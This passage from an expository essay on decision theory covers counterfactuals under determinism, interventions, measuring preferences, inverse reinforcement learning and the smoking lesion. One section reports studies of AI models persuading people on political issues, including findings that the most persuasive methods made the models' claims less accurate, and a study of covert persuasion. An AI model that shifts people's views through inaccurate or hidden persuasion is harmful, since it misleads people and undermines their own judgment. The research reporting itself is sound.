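Lewis avoids the problem by requiring only a fact about chances. If you took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half, so the bet scores −$99.50. Joyce allows that there may be no fact about the chances either. He requires only that the probability of heads, supposing you bet, be at least the chance of heads you expect the bet to produce and at most one minus the chance of tails you expect it to produce. Both limits are 0.5 when both chances would be one half, but they are 0 and 1 when there is no fact about the chances.

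You should still refuse to pay $100, since every probability in that range gives a score between −$100 and −$99. But if the price were 50 cents, the score could be anything from −$0.50 to $0.50. Joyce's formula gives each agent a single score because it takes a particular set of probabilities as input. But two agents who agree about all the chances could reach different scores without either making a mistake.

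### When the past settles your choice

Laws of nature are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and begin the same way are the same throughout. Suppose our laws are deterministic and you choose act a. Then to ask what would have happened if you had chosen b, we have to consider a world with a different beginning or different laws.

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, presents this as a conflict between four plausible claims. (A miracle here is any violation of the actual laws.)

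- If you hadn't chosen a, there would have been no miracle.
- If you hadn't chosen a, the universe would still have begun the same way.
- If you hadn't chosen a, something that is actually true would have been false.
- If two things would each have been true, then whatever follows from both would have been true as well.

The same beginning and the same laws entail everything that actually happens. So if the first two claims are right, the last one implies that everything would have been just as it is, including your choice of a, which contradicts the third.

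Lewis gives up the first claim. If you had chosen b, he thinks, there would have been a small miracle shortly beforehand, such as a neuron firing that did not in fact fire. Another philosopher, Cian Dorr, gives up the second and says that the universe would have begun differently. Both answers cause trouble for CDT, because somebody can offer you a bet on the thing that would have changed. Say you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in state c:

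| | The universe began in state c | It began in some other state |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take a. But suppose that choosing differently would have required a different beginning, and let q be the probability that you take a. If you take a, you get $10, but b would have paid $11. If you take b, you get $1, and a would have paid nothing. So a scores 10q, and b scores 11q + (1 − q) = 10q + 1. CDT therefore recommends b whatever q is, although you are certain to get $1 if you take b and $10 if you take a. Lewis's view has the same problem with a bet on whether there is ever a miracle.

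Gallow adapted these bets from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Ahmed's example, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, has the same payoffs as Hedden's two bets. Billy offers Suzie a choice of bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
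| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie believes in determinism, so, much as in Hedden's case, she is sure to lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. But on Lewis's view the distant past would have been the same whichever bet she took. Since P is only about the distant past and the actual laws, it has the same probability whichever bet we suppose she takes. CDT therefore values Bet 1 at $9 more than Bet 2, even though Bet 1 is sure to lose. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

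Sobel and Joyce reply that Suzie has no decision to make, since each possible past leaves her only one act. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that by Sobel's reasoning nobody in a deterministic world ever has a decision to make. Joyce is more careful, saying that you lack a decision only when the problem has to be described using facts that determine your choice, as it does when you are betting on those facts. But Sandgren and Williamson think that even then some advice is better than other advice. In one of their cases, two possible pasts determine that you do act 1, which is worth −100 in the first and 200 in the second. Only one past determines that you do act 2, which is worth 100 in that past. Barbara is almost certain of the first past, and Ian of the second. It seems that Barbara should do act 2 and Ian should do act 1, but Joyce's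 view gives neither of them any advice.

Sandgren and Williamson propose ignoring any combination of act and hypothesis that you are certain would break the laws of nature. You then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one and take the average as usual. For Suzie, this rules out taking Bet 1 when P is true and Bet 2 when P is false, so Bet 1 scores −$1 and Bet 2 scores $1.

An act's score under the new theory can differ greatly from its score under ordinary CDT. Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she knows that if it is true, the laws determine that she won't bet. The bet's score under ordinary CDT is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. Under the new theory it is −$10, because winning the bet would break the laws and so is excluded. In Newcomb's problem you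 don't know of any outcome that would break the laws, so none is excluded and you still take both boxes.

The rule's weakness is that it requires certainty. If Suzie were only 99% sure that P settles which bet she takes, a strict reading of the rule would exclude nothing, and the advice would switch from Bet 2 back to Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson don't take a firm position on this case. They suggest that a tiny doubt could matter, because it makes an impossible win merely unlikely, but they also consider ignoring outcomes once confidence passes some threshold.

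Gallow prefers to keep the first two of his four claims and reject the last. He holds fixed whatever your choice doesn't causally influence, including the laws and the beginning of the universe. His model of the first pair of bets has variables for your choice, how the universe began, and your winnings. It has no arrow from your choice to the beginning, so if you intervene to choose b, the beginning stays at c and you win $1. CDT then recommends a, as it should. A similar model works for the bet on a miracle.

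Gallow admits that writing down a model proves nothing. He could just as easily write one in which Trump's win in 2016 depended on whether Gallow cut his toenails on election day. He therefore adds a theory of which models are correct. One of its rules is that every combination of the values of a variable and its direct causes must be possible. This rule excludes a model in which your choice, the miracle and the beginning jointly determine your winnings, because no possible world combines choice b, no miracle and beginning c.

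This gives sensible scores for both of his bets, but it means that no single possible world represents how things would have gone. Joyce's formula averages over complete worlds, so it can't use such counterfactuals. This approach also doesn't seem to help Suzie. Her bet is on the distant past and the actual laws, and if she holds both fixed, Bet 1 still looks $9 better. Her case suggests that the payoffs, the past and the laws are not enough to determine a causal score. You also have to say what to give up when you suppose an act that the past rules out.

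### Is a choice an intervention?

In the jazz example, do(A=1) only removes an equation from a model. Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, treat an intervention as an event in the world, which has a probability and on which you can condition. They argue that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced. On their account, both theories can use Jeffrey's formula, but EDT conditions on the act and CDT conditions on an intervention that brings the act about.

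The proposal assumes the causal Markov condition, which is that once you know a variable's direct causes, the variable gives you further information only about its effects. Suppose an event causes your act, has no causes in the graph, and affects everything else only through the act. Such an event, called an intervention, should be no evidence about anything that your act doesn't influence. In Newcomb's problem, an intervention to take one box doesn't change the probability that the opaque box is full, so Jeffrey's formula favors taking both. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) extends the idea to stranger problems involving crystal balls and time travellers.

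Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no intervention to condition on. Suppose your disposition fully determines your choice, and the predictor sometimes errs only because her evidence of your disposition is imperfect. Then nothing outside the causal graph affects your choice, so no intervention occurs. You still have to decide, just as a robot does, even though almost nobody thinks a robot is free of its causes.

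Even if there is such an event, it may be the wrong one to condition on. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in your muscles sometimes make you take one box. They are independent of your disposition, so they count as interventions. But if you condition on them, you are scoring a muscle twitch you have no control over.

Schwarz's remaining objection applies even to agents whose choices really are interventions. Suppose you know that an intervention I and an outcome O are causally unrelated, but you don't know how likely either of them is. You are undecided between two hypotheses:

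| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Your confidence in the hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the intervention I | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of the outcome O | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Your confidence after learning of I | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Before you learn anything, the probability of O is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. On each hypothesis, I and O are independent. But I is much more likely on H1, so learning that I happened raises your confidence in H1 to 0.9. The probability of O is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If you learn instead that I didn't happen, it falls to 0.18. So if O is worth $100 to you, then by Jeffrey's formula intervening is worth $64 more than not intervening, even though you are certain it makes no difference to O.

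These beliefs are not irrational. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern (2024) imagines that you consult two weather forecasters, one of whom you know to be right. The pessimist says there is an 80% chance of rain in New Orleans and an 80% chance of bad air in Shanghai. The optimist says 40% for each. You then see rain in New Orleans. You should now trust the pessimist more, so your confidence that the air is bad in Shanghai should rise from 60% to about 67%, even though you know that neither city's weather affects the other's. The causal Markov condition is a plausible constraint on chances, but your own probabilities can violate it when you are unsure what the chances are.

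Schwarz takes this objection from Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, which also offers a repair. Stern uses Lewis's formula, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. As Schwarz writes it out, the score is

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | do(A) & K) × V(O)

where K runs over the causal models you take seriously, O runs over the outcomes, and Cr is your confidence. You work out the score within each model and then average, using the confidence you had in the models before considering the act. In the example, the probability of O comes to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not you intervene, so the spurious $64 disappears.

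Schwarz replies that with this repair you no longer need interventions. In Newcomb's problem, you can use one causal model in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. Since the contents are fixed within each model, conditioning on taking one box gives the same result as intervening to take it. If you apply Jeffrey's formula within each model and then take Lewis's average across the models, you get two-boxing. This is more or less the theory that Lewis and Skyrms already had.

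The same method works for the jazz record, where averaging over the two kinds of household gives 0.70, the score for intervening, but you have to know that the household is the common cause. If you leave it inside a single model, conditioning gives 0.82 again. So interventions are redundant only if your hypotheses already separate everything that affects both the act and the outcome. Deciding the act by a coin toss removes the influence of common causes even if nobody has thought of them.

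Stern (2024) tries to save the original proposal by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One option is to require that you be certain of your chance of choosing each way. If the chance of I were 0.5 under both hypotheses in the table, learning of I would give you no evidence about which hypothesis was true, and the probability of O would stay at 0.5.

This isn't enough if you have evidence about the effects of your choice. Suppose you are pregnant, and an oracle tells you that your baby will be underweight. Smoking causes low birth weight, but so does a much more dangerous genetic condition. Smoking would explain the low weight and so make the genetic condition less likely, even if your smoking is an intervention. If you chose by conditioning on that intervention, you would take up smoking because it would be good news about your baby's genes, even though it can't affect them.

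Stern can exclude this case with the stronger requirement that a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. The oracle's news makes you more likely to smoke, so the chances are no longer equal. But this requirement is demanding, since most people come to most decisions already leaning one way, and Stern concedes that it may be naive. He suggests that if it is false, this could be the start of a new argument against CDT's advice.

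Replying that interventions are only hypothetical raises another problem. Stern points out that an agent who is certain not to intervene then gives every intervention probability zero, so there is no conditional probability to calculate, as with the record that you never fail to give. You can still cross out an equation and see what follows, but then you are using a causal formula, and the two sides no longer share Jeffrey's formula. You also have to assume that the other equations stay true when something from outside sets the variable, which is reasonable for an act but much less obvious for a preference.

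### Predictions that defeat themselves

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to what you would do on seeing the million. MacDermott and colleagues show that a simpler rule, where she fills the second box if she predicts that you will take only that box, can lead to a contradiction.

Suppose your rule is to take one box if it is empty and both if it is full. If the predictor expects you to take one box, she fills it, so you take both. If she expects you to take both, she leaves it empty, so you take one. She is wrong either way, however skilled she is. The problem's premise that she is nearly always right therefore can't hold when she plays against you.

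There are four possible rules, and another of them causes a different problem:

| Your rule | Predictions that would come true | What you get |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Both | $1,000 |
| One box if it is full, both if it is empty | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One box if it is empty, both if it is full | Neither | No answer |

If the agent follows the rule "one box if it is full, both if it is empty", the predictor will be right whatever she predicts. The rule could therefore be worth $1,000,000 or $1,000, and the description of the problem doesn't determine which.

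The philosopher Christopher Meacham forbids agents to follow the self-defeating rule, but the rule still has two possible payoffs. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the prediction depend on your decision rule. The predictor fills the box if your rule would have you take only that box on seeing it full. If your rule is to take one box when it is empty and both when it is full, she predicts that you would take both on seeing the million, so she leaves the box empty. You then take only the empty box and get nothing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, this rule averages $10,010, because you get $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where she fills the box by mistake. If you would take one box when it is full and both when it is empty, your rule for a full box again determines her prediction, and a perfect predictor gives you $1,000,000.

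In a causal graph of the simpler version, the arrows form a loop, because your decision depends on the prediction (you can see the box) and the prediction depends on your decision. In the corrected version, arrows run from your rule to the prediction and to your decision, and from the prediction to your decision, so there is no loop. You can then combine any level of accuracy in predicting rules with any way of responding to what you see. The loop is a problem for non-causal theories too. MacDermott and colleagues note that even the statistical claim that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers is false of someone who takes one box only when it is empty.

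### Changing a fact of logic

FDT has the most demanding requirement. You have to suppose that a fixed procedure gives a different output from the one it actually gives, even though that output is a fact of logic or arithmetic, like the sum on the two calculators.

You could estimate EDT's scores by watching other people, and CDT's by assigning them acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues add that for updateless CDT you would assign them decision rules at random. No such experiment is available for FDT, because its scores depend on what would happen if the same program had a different output. Assigning a new rule to one twin leaves the other unchanged, and replacing the source code in both shows what happens when they run a different program. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how an agent could find out what FDT requires, even in principle, and that it would take something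 like a formal theory of logical causality.

If the other player is an exact copy of you, you can guess whether its choice would change with yours. But suppose you are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an independently written program that has made the same choice as you in every game so far. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 1 if the program's output would change with yours. If it would not, defecting scores 1 more than cooperating, as it does under CDT. Both possibilities fit every game so far, and both would still fit if the two of you always made the same choice, so you cannot work out FDT's score from the record. Nor is it clear that there is a single correct score, since nobody has said exactly what it means for one program's output to depend on another's.

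Updateless EDT avoids the difficulty because it needs only observations of agents and their rules, but it still has EDT's original problem. If nobody ever follows a rule, there are no observations from which to estimate its score, and if you are certain that you don't follow it either, its score is undefined.

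## Can a preference be set by intervention and measured?

In the jazz example, the payoff was 1.05 if something set the friend's taste to T=1 without going through the household or the record. You could try to change her taste by arguing with her about John Coltrane, drugging her, or operating on her brain, or you could imagine that she had grown up in another family. Each might leave her liking jazz, but each would also change other things.

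Suppose every method of changing her taste always works. If she likes jazz because she grew up with it, she lives in a jazz household. You give records to 80% of those households, so the expected payoff is 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08. If you win her over by argument after you have decided about the record, it is 1.05. If the record itself makes her like jazz, it is 1.10. A drug that makes her love jazz and lose interest in her children also gives 1.05, but only because the formula for U leaves out the children. So "if she had liked jazz" has no single payoff until you specify what would have changed her taste and what would have stayed the same.

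### Fat-handed interventions

A fat-handed intervention changes variables besides its target, so any effect it has could be due to those instead. Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, argue that interventions on psychological variables are nearly always fat-handed. In a drug trial, the experimenter can make sure that the pill contains nothing else that affects recovery. Psychologists can't produce a feeling directly, so they have to use instructions, tasks and stories. At present they can't make people feel a loss of control, for example, without also changing their motivation, attention or anxiety.

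One example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a resource that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, people resist a plate of cookies and then do worse on a second task that needs self-control. But resisting cookies could also make people angry or less motivated, and either could explain the poor performance. (The effect may not exist, since a replication across many laboratories found it to be close to zero.) Psychologists measure these variables indirectly, through what people report and do, so it is hard even to check how fat-handed an intervention was.

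An experimenter can hand out records at random and measure the effect on people's tastes, which is no harder in principle than a drug trial. It is much harder to find out what a taste causes, because the cause is inside the mind. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, adds that psychological interventions are usually soft, meaning that they influence a variable without fixing its value. Giving a friend the record is a soft intervention on taste because it raises the chance of liking jazz by 0.2, whereas do(T=1) makes every friend like it.

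Baumgartner (2018), in *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation*, raises a problem that better experiments wouldn't solve. Many philosophers think that mental states are distinct from brain states but can't change unless the brain changes too. If so, anything that changes the friend's liking for jazz also changes the brain state underlying it. If she then buys a saxophone, you could show that the liking was responsible only by changing it while holding the brain state fixed, which is impossible. Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, describes this as an argument that mental states, so understood, have no effects. The 2018 paper itself concludes that there can be no empirical evidence that they have any.

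The philosopher James Woodward replies that one shouldn't try to hold the underlying state fixed. That seems right for calculating payoffs. If you suppose that the friend likes jazz, you also suppose that she has the brain state that goes with liking it, and you don't need to work out how much each contributes to the payoff.

### Which liking for jazz?

Many different brains would match, though, and they might not all lead to the same payoff. Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* illustrates it with total cholesterol. The total includes HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. A patient can have the same total with low HDL and high LDL or with medium levels of both. So there is no single answer to what would happen to her heart at that total, even in an experiment with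 no confounding or random error.

Now suppose some friends who like jazz enjoy it as background music, which is worth 0.5, and others are enthusiasts, which is worth 1.5. The payoff of setting T=1 is then 0.55 if the intervention produces only background listeners and 1.55 if it produces only enthusiasts. The payoff is 1.05 only if the intervention produces equal numbers of each.

Many psychological terms may cover things that differ even more than this. In *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, Eronen (2024) gives the example of "impaired concentration", which patients use to describe a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. He argues that a questionnaire can validly measure something only if that thing causes the answers. If three different conditions cause people to report impaired concentration, the questionnaire doesn't measure any single thing.

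You can ask what would happen if a preference were different, even if nobody could change it cleanly. Nobody can double the mass of the Moon, but we know doing so would raise the tides. Eronen points out that the interventionist theory of causation requires only a coherent conception of how someone could change the cause. MacDermott and colleagues require a causal model to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. Every combination of interventions then has a definite probability distribution. In the jazz model, you can stipulate that the intervention changes only taste and its effects, and that every liking for jazz is worth the same. The payoff is then exactly 1.05.

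This is a good answer to the objection that the operation is impossible, but it doesn't solve the cholesterol problem. Doubling the Moon's mass is unambiguous because the tides depend on its mass, whatever it is made of. The effects of a preference may depend on the form it takes, so the stipulation has to specify that form.

### Estimating a payoff without an experiment

Suppose you have settled what the payoff means and want to estimate it, but can't assign anything at random. You have only notes on 100 households from the years when you gave records by habit:

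| | Friends with a record | Of whom like jazz | Friends without one | Of whom like jazz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz household | 40 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| Other household | 10 | 4 | 40 | 8 |

Of the 50 friends with a record, 36 like jazz, which is the 72% you get by conditioning. To find the effect of giving a record, you calculate the average payoff separately for each kind of household, and then weight the results by how common each kind is overall:

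E[U | do(A=a)] = Σ P(C=c) × E[U | A=a, C=c]

This is the back-door adjustment formula. It gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 for giving a record and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 for not giving one. These are the same scores as with the coin toss, but computed without a coin. Conditioning averages the same four numbers but weights them by P(C=c | A=a).

The formula follows from what an intervention does to a causal model. The probability of any combination of household, gift and taste is a product of three factors:

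P(c) × P(a | c) × P(t | a, c)

Intervening on the gift deletes the middle factor, which represents your habits, and leaves the other two unchanged. Averaging the utility over their product gives the adjustment formula.

A back door is a path between the act and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the act. Here it runs from the gift back to the household, then through taste to utility. The formula is correct if the variables you adjust for block every back door and none of them is an effect of the act. You also need observations of both acts in both kinds of household, or some of the averages will be undefined.

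You can use the same method to estimate the payoff of setting a taste. The back doors from T to U all pass through the gift, which affects both taste and utility, so it is enough to adjust for A:

E[U | do(T=1)] = 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.05

You can get this estimate without changing anyone's taste directly or knowing which households were jazz households. But the causal graph has to be right. For example, if cheerful people take to jazz more easily and you also count a friend's cheerfulness in the utility, there is a back-door path that adjusting for the gift doesn't close. The estimate also reflects the mix of background listeners and enthusiasts you happened to observe, so it may be wrong for a drug that produces only enthusiasts.

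### Two models that no trial can separate

Even with random assignment, some facts about preferences remain out of reach however large the trial is.

Suppose an experimenter shows a message to a random half of a large group of people and then asks everybody whether they want X. In each half, 50% say yes. Here are two models of what happened:

| Without the message | With the message | Steady model | Reversal model |
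|---|---|---|---|
| Wants X | Wants X | 50% | 0% |
| Doesn't want X | Doesn't want X | 50% | 0% |
| Wants X | Doesn't want X | 0% | 50% |
| Doesn't want X | Wants X | 0% | 50% |

The share of people whose want depends on the message is 0 in the steady model and 1 in the reversal model. Both models predict that 50% of people will want X with the message and 50% without it, so every randomised trial of the message should look the same under either model. The share is well defined, but it is not identifiable from trials because nobody can observe the same person at the same moment both with and without the message.

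Rohrer and colleagues (2022) say that a causal effect implies that hypothetically intervening on one variable would change another for at least some people. In the reversal model, the message affects everybody, but its average effect is zero. Eronen argues more generally that psychologists' findings about groups don't justify conclusions about the individuals in them. The difference between average and individual effects matters for any score based on what people would have wanted without the message. If an assistant shows the message and then gives X to whoever wants it, everybody in the steady model gets what they would have wanted anyway, while nobody in the reversal model does.

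The jazz example has a milder version of the problem. In both kinds of household, the record raises the share of friends who like jazz by 20 percentage points. The structural equations used a single resistance score, which implies that the record causes 20% of friends to like jazz and stops nobody from liking it. But the same percentages fit a model in which it causes 40% to like jazz and stops 20% from liking it. For the friend who got a record and likes jazz, the chance that she would have liked it anyway is 0.72 with a single resistance score, but 8/9 × 1/2 + 1/9 × 0, or about 0.44, in the other model.

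If you assume the record never puts anyone off, the share it changes must be 20%. That assumption may be reasonable for a gift, but it is less reasonable for a political message, since people sometimes react against those. Asking people before and after the message would also help, but only if you can assume they would have given the same answer twice without the message.

### An experiment on persuasion

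Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults in total. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements of a political opinion before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The treatment conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

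The strongest models available in May 2025 had large effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved the average by 11.76 points, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.51. In the experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month.

The experiment is good evidence about the average effect of these conversations on what people say they think, but it doesn't show how many people changed their minds. The average would rise by 11.76 points if everybody moved by that amount, or if about 12% of people went from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved. It could also rise by that much if many people moved towards the model's position and a smaller number moved away from it.

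Besides changing people's opinions, the conversations gave them new information. The most persuasive instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If participants then voted differently, you couldn't attribute that to the change in opinion alone.

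The method of delivery also makes a big difference. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation shifted 1,406 people's views on universal basic income by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion.

What people say may also differ from what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could sign a petition after the conversation and rated their attitude towards it. The researchers measured both because work in other fields had found that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour.

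### Does behaviour reveal a preference?

If you distrust what people say they want, you might try to infer it from what they do. Economists have done this since Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference, by assuming that people choose rationally. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, extends the idea to long sequences of acts. It looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation.

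Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if you try to infer a person's preferences without assuming that she is rational. They describe her by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns R into a decision rule π, so p(R) = π. You can observe π, and you want to know R.

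Their first theorem is that for any decision rule π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. So even if you knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, you couldn't rule out any reward function. A friend who plays jazz every evening may love jazz and be good at getting what she loves, may hate it and reliably choose what she hates most, or may want nothing and play it out of habit.

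Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude the last two, though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program needs only one more step, applying the planner to the reward function, to generate the decision rule, so no explanation can be much simpler than the decision rule. These two are hardly more complicated than it. For the friend who wants nothing, you write down what she does and add a reward function that is always zero. For the friend who hates whatever she does, you give each of her acts a reward of −1 and everything else a reward of 0, and add a planner that picks the lowest number.

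A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and state it as a conjecture. They have a tighter argument about opposites. Take the true explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and use a planner that reverses the signs back before doing anything else. The behaviour is identical, and the program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity therefore gives you almost no reason to think that a person wants something and not its exact opposite. (One can rig a programming language to avoid these results, but they hold for any language in which such operations are short.)

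In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, which only four tens would beat, and Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If you could read the program Alice was running, you could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior to decide. But you would need to know what its variables stood for, which is hard to work out when the program is a human brain.

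The theorem also limits what you can conclude from operating on someone's brain. Suppose a surgeon operates on Alice's brain, and she then pursues a new goal efficiently. She may now want the new goal, or the operation may have left her preferences unchanged but stopped them from guiding her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions fit everything she does before and after the operation. So even a surgeon who could produce any behaviour he liked couldn't tell from the behaviour alone that he had set the preference variable.

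People regularly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that no amount of observation could supply them.

### What you can infer once you know how someone plans

Suppose you do know how a person plans. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions you still couldn't tell apart with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping, which changes a reward function R into

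R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present situation, a is the act, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is the factor by which the person discounts each later step. Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation, which the person gains on entering the situation and loses on leaving it. Over an endless series of steps, these gains and losses all cancel except −Φ for the situation she started in. She can't change where she started, so Φ makes no difference to what she should do.

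Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose a friend enters a raffle in which she is equally likely to win a jazz record or a pop record. She may value the jazz record at 10 and the pop record at 0, or the other way round. Either way the raffle is worth 5 to her, so her decision to enter doesn't indicate which record she wants. If the organisers change the chance of the jazz record to 90%, the raffle is worth 9 to her if she wants jazz and 1 if she wants pop. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward can depend on how an act turns out, and the probabilities change, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give almost any expected reward under the new probabilities.

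This ambiguity is often harmless. If you only want to find the best decision rule for the conditions in which you observed the person, most kinds of data are good enough. But the ambiguity is a serious problem for counterfactual payoffs, which are usually about conditions you haven't observed.

You can also ask people to compare two courses of events. If they never make mistakes, you learn only which one is better. You can learn how much better it is from people who make mistakes more often when the options are closer in value, as long as you know exactly how their error rate depends on the difference.

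*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the assumptions that economists and computer scientists use to get a single answer. A common one is that the log of the ratio between two options' probabilities equals the difference in their values. Suppose a friend plays jazz on 73% of evenings and sits in silence on the rest, and that tonight's choice has no effect on later evenings. The log of 73/27 is about 1, so jazz is worth about 1 more to her than silence. If silence is worth 0, jazz is worth about 1 and she enjoys it. But if she dreads silence and it is worth −3, jazz is worth about −2 and she plays it only because silence is worse.

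To choose between these, you can assume you know the value of one option, which economists call an anchor, in every situation. You also need to know how she discounts the future and what she believes her acts will lead to. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. With these, you can calculate the rest of her reward function. Rawat and Rust warn that the assumption about the anchor is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly but may wrongly predict what she would do in other conditions.

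If you can experiment, you can replace the anchor with a second set of conditions. When her acts have sufficiently different consequences in the two settings, her behaviour in both determines the reward function up to a constant. This still depends on knowing how she plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing more settings doesn't solve the problem they describe. You can also assume a preference and infer beliefs from behaviour. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game, and used their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

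All these methods assume that the person already knows what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out, such as a person who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. If you assume only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, you can predict her favourite well by guessing whatever she chose last, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she likes everything else. To get that guarantee, they assume that she more often chooses options that seem better to her, according to a known formula, and that her estimates of what she likes converge on the truth. If you also fix the sum of her values, you can then work them out from how often she chooses each option.

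## What if a choice reveals what the chooser wants?

People sometimes learn what they want by noticing what they do, as an observer would. Someone who keeps ordering fish may conclude that she likes fish more than she thought. This creates a problem only if her preferences are also evidence about something else, such as her health, because her choice is then evidence about her health too. EDT and CDT can disagree about whether she should consider that evidence when choosing.

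### The smoking lesion

Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, half of all people have a brain lesion that gives 60% of them lung cancer, while only 10% of everyone else gets it. The lesion also affects what people want. Of those who have it, 80% want to smoke, compared with 20% of the rest. Finally, 90% of people who want to smoke do so, and so do 10% of people who don't want to (their friends talk them into it). In a typical group of 1,000:

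| | Smokers | Of whom get cancer | Non-smokers | Of whom get cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to smoke | 450 | 225 | 50 | 25 |
| Don't want to smoke | 50 | 10 | 450 | 90 |
| Everyone | 500 | 235 | 500 | 115 |

Suppose smoking is worth 10 to you and cancer is worth −100. Since 47% of smokers get cancer and 23% of non-smokers do, EDT seems to score smoking at 10 − 47 = −37 and not smoking at −23, and so to recommend not smoking. But smoking doesn't give anyone the lesion. If you intervene on smoking, the chance of cancer is 35% either way, so CDT scores smoking at 10 − 35 = −25 and not smoking at −35. People disagree about Newcomb's problem, but *Realistic Newcomb Problems* observes that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice here.

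EDT's sum is odd, though. Smoking is worth 10 only to people who want to smoke, so if you know that it is worth 10 to you, you seem to know already which row of the table you are in.

### The tickle defence

Among people who want to smoke (the top row), half of the smokers get cancer, and so do half of the non-smokers. If you condition on wanting to smoke, EDT scores smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and not smoking at −50. It now recommends smoking, by the same margin as CDT.

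This is the tickle defence of EDT, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. A tickle is any feeling that tells you about the hidden cause before you act. Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has one, because she can notice her own beliefs and desires. His argument goes like this:

1. The lesion influences a rational person's choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best.
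2. By the time she chooses, she knows what she believes and desires.
3. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, smokers are no more likely to have the lesion than non-smokers.
4. So once she takes her own beliefs and desires into account, smoking is no evidence of cancer, and EDT agrees with CDT.

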